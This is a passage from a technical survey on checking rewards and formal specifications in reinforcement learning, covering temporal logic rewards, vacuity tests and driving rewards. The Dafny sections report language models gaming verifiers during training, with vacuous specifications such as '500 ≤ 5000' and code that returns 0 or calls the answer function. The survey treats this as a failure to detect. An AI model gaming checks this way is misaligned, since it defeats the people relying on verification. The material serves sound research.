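*LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2025) adds rewards for partial progress. It lists the cycles in the automaton that lead back to an accepting state and divides a reward of 1 equally among the transitions of a cycle. In the patrol, reaching A would earn 1/2 and then reaching B another 1/2. Each transition earns its share only once per round, so a robot that keeps returning to A without visiting B gets nothing more. This is the same repair as the "already rewarded"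 state in the coffee machine, except that the record resets after each completed round.

Shah and colleagues also consider robots that have an ordinary reward to maximise, such as saving power, on top of the LTL goal. They add the two rewards together and multiply the LTL part by a weight λ. The goal takes priority if λ exceeds

(R_max − R_min)/(ε(1 − γ)),

where R_max and R_min are the limits of the ordinary reward per step, γ is its discount factor, and ε is the gap in LTL value between the best policies and all others. For the deterministic policies in the patrol, ε is 10 − 9 = 1, so an ordinary reward between 0 and 1 with γ = 0.99 needs a weight above 100. If nobody knows ε, the weight has to be found by trial and error.

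### Checking the reward against the formula

Anyone with a model of the environment can test a reward before training on it. The check compares two probabilities:

1. Compute the highest probability of satisfying the formula, as above.
2. Compute the optimal policy for the reward in the same product, using the discount factors planned for training.
3. Fix that policy, which turns the product into a Markov chain, a model with random moves but no choices. Compute the probability that the chain ends up in a set of states where accepting transitions continue forever.
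4. If this probability is below the maximum, the reward is faulty.

Although step 2 produces a policy, it does so by solving equations and not by training, so this is still a static check. If several actions tie, the program should keep all the optimal ones and find the lowest probability of satisfying the formula that they allow. For the patrol, the results are:

| Reward | Wait | Ramp | Ring | Best policy satisfies the formula |
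|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step in A or B, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 2.13 | with probability 0 |
| 1 per accepting transition, γ = 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 1.54 | with probability 0.9 |
| Final state, no discount | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | with probability 1 |
| Two discounts, 0.99 and 0.99999 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.991 | with probability 1 |
| Two discounts, both 0.99 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.105 | with probability 0.9 |

The third row assumes that the program breaks ties at random.

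The check is most useful when the model is a simplified version of the real task. A designer can test the translation on a small map and then train on the full one, though passing on the small map doesn't guarantee that the discount factors are close enough to 1 for the full map. If a model of the full task is available, the model checker can already produce a policy that satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability, so training on a reward may be unnecessary.

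The check also covers only optimal policies, and a trained policy usually keeps some randomness. Suppose the robot goes round the ring but takes the ramp once in every 1,000 laps on average. With the settings of Bozkurt and colleagues, this policy has a value of about 0.983, close to the optimal 0.991. But the robot is certain to take the ramp eventually, so it satisfies the formula with probability only 0.9. A designer who cares about the formula should therefore run step 3 again on the trained policy, as Sadigh and colleagues recommend for their method. This takes only a standard graph algorithm.

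### Learning the goal without a model

When no model is available, the agent must learn the environment's probabilities itself. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked which LTL goals an algorithm can learn with a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. For any tolerance ε and failure rate δ, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the highest possible. The number of steps it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and must not depend on anything else about the environment.

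They prove that an LTL goal is learnable in this sense only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run has met it. "A holds now and at the next step" meets this condition, but F A, G¬C and the patrol goal don't.

The proof uses two environments that look the same until something rare happens. In both, the agent starts in a state with two actions and wants to reach a state h. In one environment, the first action leads to h with probability p and the second leads to a dead end with probability p. In the other environment, the actions are swapped. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. Until it has seen one of the rare moves, it can only guess which action is right. To be right with probability at least 1 − δ in both environments, it needs at least

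log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

steps of experience. For δ = 0.1, that is about 160 steps if p is 0.01 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be as small as we like, no fixed number of steps is enough. A simulator that lets the agent try any action in any state doesn't help.

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur and colleagues (2021) independently proved a result that Yang and colleagues describe as a weaker version of their own theorem.

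This doesn't contradict the convergence proofs for the rewards above, which allow unlimited training and discount factors as close to 1 as needed. Yang et al. tested the algorithms of Sadigh et al., Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al. on environments of this kind, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of steps needed to learn a nearly optimal policy with probability 0.9 grew rapidly as p fell.

The theorem is about guarantees that hold in every environment, so knowing something about the environment can make a guarantee possible. In 2014, Brázdil and colleagues gave an algorithm whose guarantee holds if the user knows a lower limit on the probabilities of the possible moves. A designer can also set a deadline, which makes the goal finite, or change the logic. Delgrange recommends discounted temporal logics, in which later events count for less, because they keep much of LTL's expressive power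 and are learnable.

Omitting a tiny probability from the model can also make the static check wrong. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping into C on each lap of the ring, and the designer's model leaves this out. The checker reports a satisfaction probability of 1, but the true probability is 0, because a robot that patrols forever will eventually slip. The formula therefore favors the ramp, which has a probability of 0.9. The reward of Bozkurt and colleagues still gives the ring about 0.991 and ranks it above the ramp. Most designers would agree with that ranking, since the robot can expect to complete a million laps before it slips, so in this case the formula fails to express what the designer wants.

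### Deadlines and distances

Another practical weakness of the patrol formula is that a robot can satisfy it while doubling the time between visits after every round. Signal temporal logic (STL) can express a deadline because its operators can have time limits. For example, G F[0,30] A means that at every moment, the robot will be in A within the next 30 seconds. STL's propositions are inequalities about measured quantities, such as "the robot's position is greater than 3".

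STL also gives each run a robustness score, which measures how far the run is from breaking or meeting the formula. If the robot has to be beyond position 3 and is at 3.5, the score is 0.5. For "always", the run's score is the lowest score at any moment, and for "eventually" it is the highest.

Researchers have often used this score as a reward, but a high average score doesn't imply reliable success. Suppose one policy scores 10 in three runs out of ten and −1 in the rest, and another scores 1 every time. The first policy has the higher average, 2.3, but breaks the formula in seven runs out of ten. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) therefore maximise the probability of satisfying the formula and use robustness mainly to compare policies.

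The method translates an STL formula into an automaton with a clock. Whenever a new deadline starts, the automaton adds an entry with its own clock to a list, all of which the agent can see. Each entry carries a share of the reward, which is lost if the deadline passes. If the list is full, the automaton discards new entries along with their shares, so running out of memory can lower the reward but can't produce a false success.

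Accepting states give a reward of r and have a discount factor of 1 − r, while the discount factor elsewhere is 1 − r². For the patrol, r = 0.1 is too large, since it makes the ring worth about 0.56 and the ramp 0.9. At r = 0.01 the ring is worth about 0.918, so the ranking is right. But in their experiments, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai set both discount factors to 0.99, the default in their training software. The last row of the table shows this setting.

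The paper proves that a policy with a return of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. This guarantee is weak because it covers only policies that are in accepting states at every step. If a robot needs 50 steps to reach its first accepting state, its return can't exceed 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, even if it never fails. A high return below 1 doesn't show that a policy satisfies the formula, since a robot that spends 500 steps in accepting states and then breaks the formula for good still gets about 0.993.

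The method nevertheless did well in five simulated control tasks with episodes of up to 500 steps. The agent had to visit a region on the right and then one on the left, return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit, and stay within outer limits. Agents trained with the new machines satisfied this formula in all or nearly all test runs. Agents trained on robustness scores did much worse once the formula included the 30-step deadline, even when they could see a full record of the episode. The equal discount factors probably did little harm in these tasks, which are an easier test than a patrol would be, because the visits only had to happen once. After that, a successful agent stays in accepting states, so it can't gain by scoring more often.

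Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, keep the reward machine and use STL only to define its events. They argue that translating a whole formula into a machine usually produces a large automaton that is hard to interpret. An event can be a short formula about recent behaviour, for example that the agent has been stuck in the same place for some time, and the machine can then end the episode.

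Machines like these are small enough for the loop search described for the delivery robot. The framework can also run several machines in parallel and take a weighted sum of their rewards. The search then has to examine the combined machine, because a loop that loses one point in one machine may gain two in another.

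## Dafny specifications that are too weak: goals met without doing the work

The patrol formula described its task correctly, but the rewards made from it were faulty. A formal goal can also be too weak, so that an agent can meet it without doing the work. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Re:Form*, when they trained language models to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny. Dafny is a programming language whose built-in verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification on every possible input. The models earned reward when their output compiled and when the verifier accepted it.

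The verifier sometimes fails to prove a true specification, but it never accepts a false one. The models learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove and to write clauses that could not fail. For one program, a model wrote a guarantee that 500 ≤ 5000 and that "abc" equals "abc". For another, it wrote a guarantee that each item in the output is a number "or true", which holds for any item.

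### A sorting program that returns nothing

A specification's preconditions state what must be true of the input, and its postconditions state what the program guarantees about the output. For a sorting program, an obvious postcondition is that the output is in order, meaning that output[i] ≤ output[j] whenever i < j. A program that always returns an empty list meets this postcondition, and so does one that always returns [0, 0]. To rule these out, the designer needs a second postcondition requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

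Preconditions can weaken a specification too. If the precondition requires an empty input, a program that does nothing meets both postconditions. If no input can satisfy the precondition, every program passes.

To discourage weak specifications, Yan and colleagues added what they call a subset reward. It compares the model's specification with a reference, which another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written. The model earns the reward if the verifier can prove two implications:

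- reference precondition ⇒ new precondition
- reference precondition ⇒ (new postcondition ⇒ reference postcondition).

The first implication means that the new specification covers every input that the reference covers. The second means that, on those inputs, it allows no output that the reference forbids. If the reference has both sorting postconditions and the model writes only "the output is in order", the second implication fails, because the model's version allows an empty list as the output for [2, 1]. If the model requires the input to be empty, the first implication fails.

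For their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, the results on 512 unseen programs were:

| Training | Accepted by the verifier | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Then verifier reward | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| Then verifier and subset rewards | 85.9% | 55.3% |

The verifier reward raised acceptance by almost 30 percentage points but the share of strong specifications by only 3. After training, at most 40% of accepted specifications were as strong as the reference, compared with at most 54% before. With the subset reward, acceptance was somewhat lower, but up to 64% of accepted specifications were as strong as the reference. The verifier reward produced the same pattern in a model half the size, where acceptance rose from 53.3% to 89.1% and the share of strong specifications rose from 27.9% to 30.7%.

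One of the programs searches a square grid for a cell marked "p", for princess, and returns its position. The reference specification assumes that there is a princess and guarantees that the program finds her. A model trained on the verifier reward wrote a specification that guarantees only that each coordinate is at least −1 and less than the grid's width. A model trained with the subset reward wrote one that drops the assumption and guarantees that the answer (−1, −1) means there is no princess, and that an answer without a −1 gives her position.

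As printed, this last specification allows the answer (−1, 0), which the reference forbids. The second implication is therefore false, although Yan and colleagues call the specification strictly stronger than the reference. They insert the comparison into the program before verifying it, so the verifier may have used facts about the code as well as the two specifications. If that happened often, 55.3% is too high. The references can also be weak, and the trained models sometimes found important properties that Claude had left out.

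### Vacuity: replacing part of a formula

Engineers who verify hardware and software encountered this fault long before anyone used specifications as rewards. Their standard example is "every request is granted", or G(request → F grant) in linear temporal logic. If no request ever comes, the formula is vacuously true, so a model checker reports success even for a system that grants nothing.

Beer and colleagues published an efficient test for this in 1997, for a restricted class of formulas. Kupferman and Vardi (1999) extended it to more expressive logics in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking*. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe the general idea as looking for properties that hold and that one can strengthen without making them fail. The basic test has three steps:

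1. Check the formula on the system. If it fails, there is an ordinary error to fix first.
2. Replace one occurrence of a subformula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the whole formula harder to satisfy.
3. Check again. If the formula still holds, that subformula made no difference.

Replacing "F grant" with "false" gives G(request → false), which means no request ever comes. If this also holds, the original formula held vacuously. The same test applies to the sorting program. Replacing output[i] ≤ output[j] with "false" leaves a condition that holds only if the output has no two positions to compare, so the test flags the program that returns an empty list. It doesn't flag the one that returns [0, 0], because the comparison matters there.

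Replacing "request" with "true" gives GF grant, which means that the system keeps granting forever. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) describes an arbiter that satisfies this version. The arbiter controls one resource shared by two processes and grants access to each in turn, whether or not either has asked. The test would flag this arbiter, but some designers would be happy with it. *Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues) points out that engineers don't consider every vacuity a problem and that some definitions of vacuity need slow algorithms, so a user may wait a long time for a warning that doesn't matter.

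An agent can also make a goal vacuous by its own actions. Suppose a robot must deliver coffee after every call but can switch off its receiver. The goal is G(call → F delivered), and replacing "F delivered" with "false" gives G¬call. If the robot can switch off the receiver before the first call, the highest probability of satisfying either formula is 1. Some policy that is optimal for the goal therefore never delivers anything. A designer can compare these two probabilities before training, using the model checker described for the patrol robot.

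Some vacuity can be detected from the specification alone, without any system. Maoz and Shalom (2020) do this in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* by checking whether some run can satisfy a formula. For example, if a specification already contains "the robot never enters C", then "the robot never enters C with coffee" adds nothing, because no run can satisfy the first and break the second. Maoz and Shalom found that such vacuities are common in benchmarks from the literature and that their tool detects them efficiently. A similar test would catch 500 ≤ 5000, which holds for any output.

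### Can the system win by blocking its environment?

A specification can also be too strong. Suppose the arbiter must eventually grant every request but must not grant anything while an outside signal keeps the resource closed. Some runs satisfy both rules, but no arbiter can guarantee that every run will, because the signal may keep the resource closed forever. Such a specification is unrealizable. Kress-Gazit and Torfah explain the test for realizability as a game in which the environment chooses the inputs, the system chooses the outputs, and the system wins if the run satisfies the specification. The specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that wins against every environment.

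For LTL in general, solving this game can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length, as *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) notes. Designers therefore often use a restricted form called GR(1), in which the main condition is

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ).

The left side lists assumptions about what the environment will keep doing, and the right side lists what the system must then keep doing. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, by Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, gives an algorithm whose effort grows with the square of the number of states.

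The arbiter's specification becomes realizable if we assume that the resource opens again and again. But the system then also wins if an assumption is false. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows this with a robot in a maze of six cells. The robot must keep visiting two opposite corners, and a moving obstacle sometimes blocks the passage between them. The designer assumes that the obstacle keeps visiting the other two corners, so it always clears the passage eventually.

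They gave this task to slugs, a program that constructs winning strategies. In the resulting strategy, the robot waits until the obstacle has moved to the upper part of the maze, then drives into one of the obstacle's corners and stays there forever. The obstacle can no longer visit that corner, so the assumption fails and the robot satisfies the specification without visiting its own corners again. A robot trained with a reward for satisfying this specification would earn that reward for the same behavior.

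Klein and Pnueli studied this problem in *Revisiting Synthesis of GR(1) Specifications* (2010). Specifications that don't allow the trick have since been called well-separated. To test for well-separation, a program replaces the guarantees with "false" and solves the game again. The system can now win only by making an assumption fail, so any winning strategy is a way to do that. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, built tools that find such strategies and the smallest set of assumptions responsible. They tested the tools on 79 specifications and found the problem was common.

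In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024) added faster tests and a way to construct systems that never exploit the fault. Majumdar and colleagues also change the construction, accepting a strategy only if the environment can still fulfil its assumptions at every point. In the maze, the robot then waits for the obstacle to pass before crossing. Their algorithm's running time still grows with the square of the number of states.

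### Breaking the program on purpose

Another test starts from a correct program. The designer makes a small change that breaks it, such as making it drop the last item of a sorted list, and runs the verifier again. If the broken program, called a mutant, still passes, the specification doesn't cover that behaviour. The specification "the output is in order" fails this test because a sorted list with an item missing is still sorted. Related research on coverage in hardware engineering includes *Coverage metrics for temporal logic model checking* and the 1999 paper *Have I Written Enough Properties?* by Katz, Geist and Grumberg.

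If Dafny verifies a mutant, the mutant meets the specification, because the verifier accepts only true claims. Failure is weaker evidence, since a mutant may meet the specification without the verifier being able to prove it. For example, the change may have also broken a hint that the proof relied on. Mutants that return a constant are useful here because they need almost no proof.

In a small experiment of this kind, Yan and colleagues had their trained model write specifications for six short programs, some with hidden assumptions and some with bugs. Dafny rejected faulty absolute-value and maximum functions because they violated the model's postconditions. A program for the absolute difference of two numbers passed, but with a weaker postcondition. The specification for a search program had non-trivial postconditions but also contained an indexing error.

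All these tests can run before training, provided that the specification exists by then:

| Test | Also needs | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity in a system | a model or program | one more check per replaced subformula |
| Vacuity in the specification | nothing | one satisfiability test per element |
| Realizability | assumptions about the environment | one game, quadratic in the number of states for GR(1) |
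| Well-separation | the same | another game of the same kind |
| Mutation | a correct program | one verifier run per mutant |
| Comparison with a reference | a reference specification | two proofs |

In *Re:Form*, the models wrote the specifications during training, so the reward had to include a comparison with the reference specifications. A developer could still have tested those references before training.

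### Weak specifications in a training set

More commonly, the specification is fixed and the model writes the program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 Dafny tasks of this kind. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed verification, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if the model had altered the preconditions or postconditions. The average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

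Tan then inspected the model's answers to five of the held-out tasks and found that some of the reward came from faults in the specifications. One task, about packing cowbells, required only that the result be at least 0, and the model returned 0. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the gain came from such faults.

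The rule against altered specifications could not catch this, because the model had not altered the specification. *SafeVerify*, a tool for the proof language Lean, has the same limit. It compares a submission with the original statement and rejects changed definitions and extra axioms, but it doesn't test whether the original statement was strong enough.

A mutation test would have caught the cowbell task before training. Trying three constant answers on each of the 883 tasks would take 2,649 verifier runs, while Tan's training run made about 200,000. The test would not have caught the farm task, because its postcondition allows only the correct answer. For that task, the designer could mark the function as "ghost", Dafny's label for code that exists only for proofs, so that the program can't call it.

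Tan instead had Claude Opus 4.5 score a larger collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks for how faithfully the specification matched the description, how much of the solution it gave away, and how difficult the task was. Only 1,149 tasks passed. The rejected 51% included tasks that were just too easy, so the share with weak specifications is smaller, and it depends on a language model's judgment. When Tan trained on the filtered tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end. These tasks were harder and came from more sources, so the lower reward doesn't measure the earlier hacking either. In a later run on filtered tasks, the model could read the verifier's errors and try again, and its pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

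Kress-Gazit and Torfah point out that nobody can formally define the completeness of a specification, because it depends on what the designer wants. Suppose a shop wants its invoices sorted newest first, but the specification requires the output to contain the same invoices sorted oldest first. A program can meet this specification, every clause matters, and the verifier rejects any program that loses an invoice. But the verifier also rejects a program that sorts the invoices newest first, as the shop wants, and a mutation test would count that rejection in the specification's favour.

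## Driving rewards and the goodhart analyzer: rule-based checks

Many rewards come with no formal specification or map of the environment. The designer writes a sum of terms, such as speed minus a penalty for collisions, and starts training. A reviewer can still work through a fixed list of questions about the reward, and a program can answer some of them.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this by hand for 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train simulated or real cars. They included every such paper they found at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. For ten of the papers they reconstructed the whole training problem, mostly by writing to the researchers. They applied eight checks:

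| Check | Failure means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reward include unsafe shaping? | a fault | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and arguably 2 more |
| Does it disagree with people about which of two trips is better? | a fault | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it tolerate more risk than people do? | a fault | none of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
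| Do trained agents exploit a loophole? | a fault | one mild case |
| Does it leave out outcomes that matter? | a warning | no count |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | a warning | no count |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | a warning | all 8 teams that described their process |
| Does the paper leave out part of the training problem? | a warning | 9 of 10 papers |

Knox and colleagues count a term as shaping if it rewards a way of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, instead of an outcome, such as arriving. One paper penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. None of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely came with a separate task reward. Anyone testing whether the shaping terms come from a potential function, as in the bicycle example, would therefore first have to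 decide which terms were shaping.

The loophole check needs a trained agent, so it isn't static. The reviewer takes a recording of bad behaviour, edits it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and compares the two returns. If the bad version earns more, the reward has a loophole. The only example in the driving papers was a racing car that stuck to the centre of the track because it was rewarded for doing so, which slowed it somewhat. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers had already tuned away any worse loopholes. But a reward tuned until one algorithm drives acceptably may still fail with another algorithm, or with the same one after longer training.

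### How often may the car crash?

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared the return for a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway with the return for staying parked. They could estimate both returns for nine rewards, and seven gave the crash the higher return. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where nobody would require a crash to score lower than staying parked.

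The third check asks how much risk of a crash the reward accepts. Suppose each trip ends in a crash with probability p and otherwise reaches its destination. If U stands for the return of each outcome, driving is worth pU_crash + (1 − p)U_success on average. This equals the return for staying parked, U_idle, when

p = (U_success − U_idle)/(U_success − U_crash).

This value is the crash indifference point. Knox and colleagues use the same equation but write p for the probability of success. If arriving earns 100, staying parked earns 0 and crashing earns −50, then p = 100/150, so driving has a higher expected reward than parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than two trips in three. The table below applies the formula to four of the published rewards.

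| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive | Crash rate accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 1 trip in 26 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 1 trip in 6 |
| Driving round a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | any |
| Driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | any |

The paper prints −515.71 for the crash in the crowd, but its formula gives about −2,342, which agrees with its final result.

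When a crash earns more than staying parked, the formula gives a p above 1, so driving has a higher expected reward than parking at any crash rate. This happens with the roundabout reward, which gives the car 49 points for every second of driving and deducts 11 for a crash. Crashing halfway also loses the car 612.5 points because the trip is cut short, so an agent that can drive well still has a reason to avoid it. But a crash just before the destination loses only about 11 points out of 1,225.

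To compare the rewards with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted each indifference point into kilometres per collision. The result is 0.11 km for the intersection reward and 1.02 km for the crowd reward. From US accident statistics and a study of drink-driving, they estimate that drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about once every 2,000 km. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as these drivers would therefore count as acceptable.

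These calculations rest on guesses about trip lengths and speeds, and they leave out discounting, although training in nearly all the papers used it. Leaving it out matters less here than it did for the boat. Discounting the intersection reward by 0.99 per step, as its designers did, lowers the accepted rate from one trip in six to about one in eight.

Rearranging the formula gives the crash return that a designer needs for a chosen level of risk:

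U_crash = U_success − (U_success − U_idle)/p.

To match the drunk teenager on trips of 1 km, with 100 for arriving and 0 for parking, the crash penalty has to be 199,900 points. In training, a beginner that crashes on every second trip would then average −99,900 by driving, so it learns to stay parked and never improves. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves, rather than keeping the reward permanently lenient. A static check of such a reward should use the final penalty.

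They also suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that designers don't have to invent weights. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued preventing a death at $11.6 million in 2020. Some outcomes are harder to price. A reward for the share of the route completed gives the same average to a taxi that always stops halfway and to one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though Knox and colleagues would prefer the second.

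### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

The crash check uses only three outcomes. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which first appeared in the abstract *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment*, covers as many as a person is willing to rank. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give the full definition. A person compares pairs of trajectories, which are records of what an agent did, or of gambles between trajectories. A program then compares the same pairs by their expected returns and calculates

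(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Their example again uses a car, with a return of 10 if it arrives, 0 if it stays parked and −50 if it crashes. They add a gamble in which the car arrives 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, for an expected return of 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, while a sensible person ranks it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

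The score depends heavily on which trajectories the person ranks. This reward's indifference point is a crash rate of 10/60, or one crash in six trips. If the gamble crashed 20% of the time, its expected reward would be −2, the two rankings would agree on every pair, and the same reward would score a perfect 1. The coefficient also gives every pair the same weight. A reward whose only mistake was ranking parking above arriving would also score 0.67, even though the resulting car would be useless rather than dangerous.

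Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if runs never end and the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. The designer can therefore score a shaped reward without separating out the shaping.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the score helps people choose between rewards. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners were shown pairs of reward functions for a small grid world and picked the one in each pair that they thought would train the better agent. The agent in this grid world has to drink before it can eat. The practitioners chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards and 93% of the time when they also saw the scores. The "expert" ranking used to compute the scores came from the task's own performance measure, so it was more consistent than a real person's might be. In this grid world, scores based on 12 trajectories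 closely tracked scores based on 1,200.

A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), asked another 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a spacecraft on a pad. Agents trained on the final rewards reached the pad 63% of the time when the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time when the designer had not. The groups had only six and five people, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. People who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

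Scoring a new reward doesn't require training an agent, so it can save a lot of computing. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used the coefficient this way in a racing game, where fully training one agent takes about ten days. In each round, a language model wrote ten rewards, and the system trained agents on the five with the highest coefficients. The preferences came from a second model that compared recordings of agents from earlier rounds. That model agreed with human experts 74% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time.

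Ma and colleagues then checked whether a higher coefficient had predicted a better agent. It did so clearly more often than chance only with about 100 preferences, and even that test included the preferences used to calculate the coefficient. Their main runs collected ten preferences per round for at most four rounds, so they conclude that the filter probably contributed little.

### What goodhart reads

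*goodhart* (Sheridan, 2026) reviews rewards automatically and needs no ranked trajectories. The user describes the task in a configuration file, on the command line or in a note attached to the reward's Python code. The description includes the discount factor, the maximum episode length and a list of reward sources.

Each reward source has a value and a type, such as "terminal" for a reward that ends the episode or "per step" for one that arrives at every step. Flags record whether the agent must act to get the reward, whether the amount depends on the state, and whether the designer intends the agent to pursue it. The last flag records some of the intent that a reward alone can't express. For a distant goal, the user can also enter an estimate of how likely the agent is to discover it.

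Of the tool's 44 rules, 19 check the reward, 13 check training settings such as the learning rate, 4 check the network's architecture, and 8 print hints about faults the tool can't detect. The tool can stop an automated build when it finds a critical problem, and AI coding assistants can call it while a user discusses a reward. The assistant then has to turn the conversation into a list of sources, and may make mistakes in doing so.

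The list can differ from the code in important ways. Sheridan's example is a reward for a walking robot, with 1 point per step for staying alive, 0.5 times the robot's velocity, and a penalty of 0.001 times the sum of its squared actions. The attached description lists values of 1, 0.5 and −0.001. At a velocity of 3, the velocity term adds 1.5 per step. With eight actions between −1 and 1, the penalty can reach 0.008. The description and the code share the same constants, so changing a weight updates both. But if the designer forgets to list a term, no rule will check it.

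A quick check needs only three numbers. For a goal worth 1, a penalty of 0.01 per step and 500 steps, the tool reports a critical fault, "death beats survival by 9.6x". An agent that wanders for 500 steps without finding the goal loses 5 points before discounting, while one that dies after ten steps loses only 0.1. This is a useful warning about the start of training, but the three numbers don't establish that the agent can die, so the warning would be a false alarm in a maze with no hazards.

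### Three rules worked through

The tool's documentation names the rules and gives some sample results, but no formulas. The arithmetic here shows the comparison needed to detect each fault, though the code may use different thresholds.

The rule for respawning rewards checks for a reward that the agent can collect repeatedly. It has to compare the total from collecting that reward repeatedly with the reward for reaching the goal, as in the boat race. For its CoastRunners example, the tool reports 800 for the loop and 100 for the goal.

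Those numbers come from the description, and the looping agent's lead over human players was much smaller in the actual game. The verdict is still right. But a user who had never noticed that the targets reappear would list them as one-time rewards and get no warning about the loop.

The idle rule checks for reward that the agent can earn without acting. In the walking example at γ = 0.99, a robot that stands still for the full 1,000 steps earns a discounted total of about 100 from the bonus for staying alive. Walking at a velocity of 1 earns about 1.5 per step, for a discounted total of 150, so the best policy is to walk. But if a fall ends the episode, a robot that is still learning and falls after 50 steps earns only about 59. It has to stay upright for about 110 steps to earn more than it would by standing still. A rule that compared only the best possible returns would pass this reward,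 while one that allowed for early falls would flag it. The flag would be correct if the agent ended up standing still.

Many of the driving rewards have the opposite fault because they never score idling above driving, even when driving is certain to end in a crash. Adding a bonus for standing still could fix some of them, but the idle rule might then flag the bonus. The designer can switch off individual warnings, which makes sense here but depends on their judgment.

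The tool has one shaping rule about cycles and another based on the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell. The tree test described for the bicycle needs the transitions between states, which a list of reward sources doesn't contain. A rule that uses such a list therefore depends on the designer to describe what happens when the agent steps back.

Such a description can also hide a loop. For the ring of six rooms, a designer might list 1 point for moving forward and −1 for moving back. These values sum to zero, but a full lap forward still earns reward. A rule that requires potential-based shaping, on the other hand, will flag some harmless rewards.

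### What the Lean proofs cover

Sheridan links 24 of the rules to theorems checked by the proof language Lean. The collection contains 103 theorems, and none uses "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The links come in three strengths:

| Label | Rules | Relation to the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 13 | The rule applies the theorem directly |
| Grounded | 7 | The theorem covers the core, and the rule adds discounting and thresholds |
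| Motivated | 4 | The theorem explains why the fault matters, and the rule uses a heuristic |

Lean guarantees that each theorem follows from its assumptions. Suppose a theorem states that no optimal policy finishes if a loop returns more than every run that finishes. This then holds for every MDP that meets the condition. Lean has not checked the Python code that tests the condition, so the code could still use the wrong power of γ. The label "verified" reflects Sheridan's own judgment that the code matches the theorem. If a user enters 20 steps for a target that takes 200 to reappear, the rule will apply a correct theorem to a game that differs from the real one.

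For the seven "grounded" rules, the unproved part includes discounting, where errors easily arise, as the bicycle example showed. No theorem establishes where a threshold should lie either, though its position can determine whether a small numerical difference triggers a warning.

The loop theorem supports flagging a reward, but it doesn't show that an unflagged reward is safe. The theorem on potential-based shaping can support passing a reward. Its converse supports only a weak warning, because the problem it describes may not occur in the user's environment.

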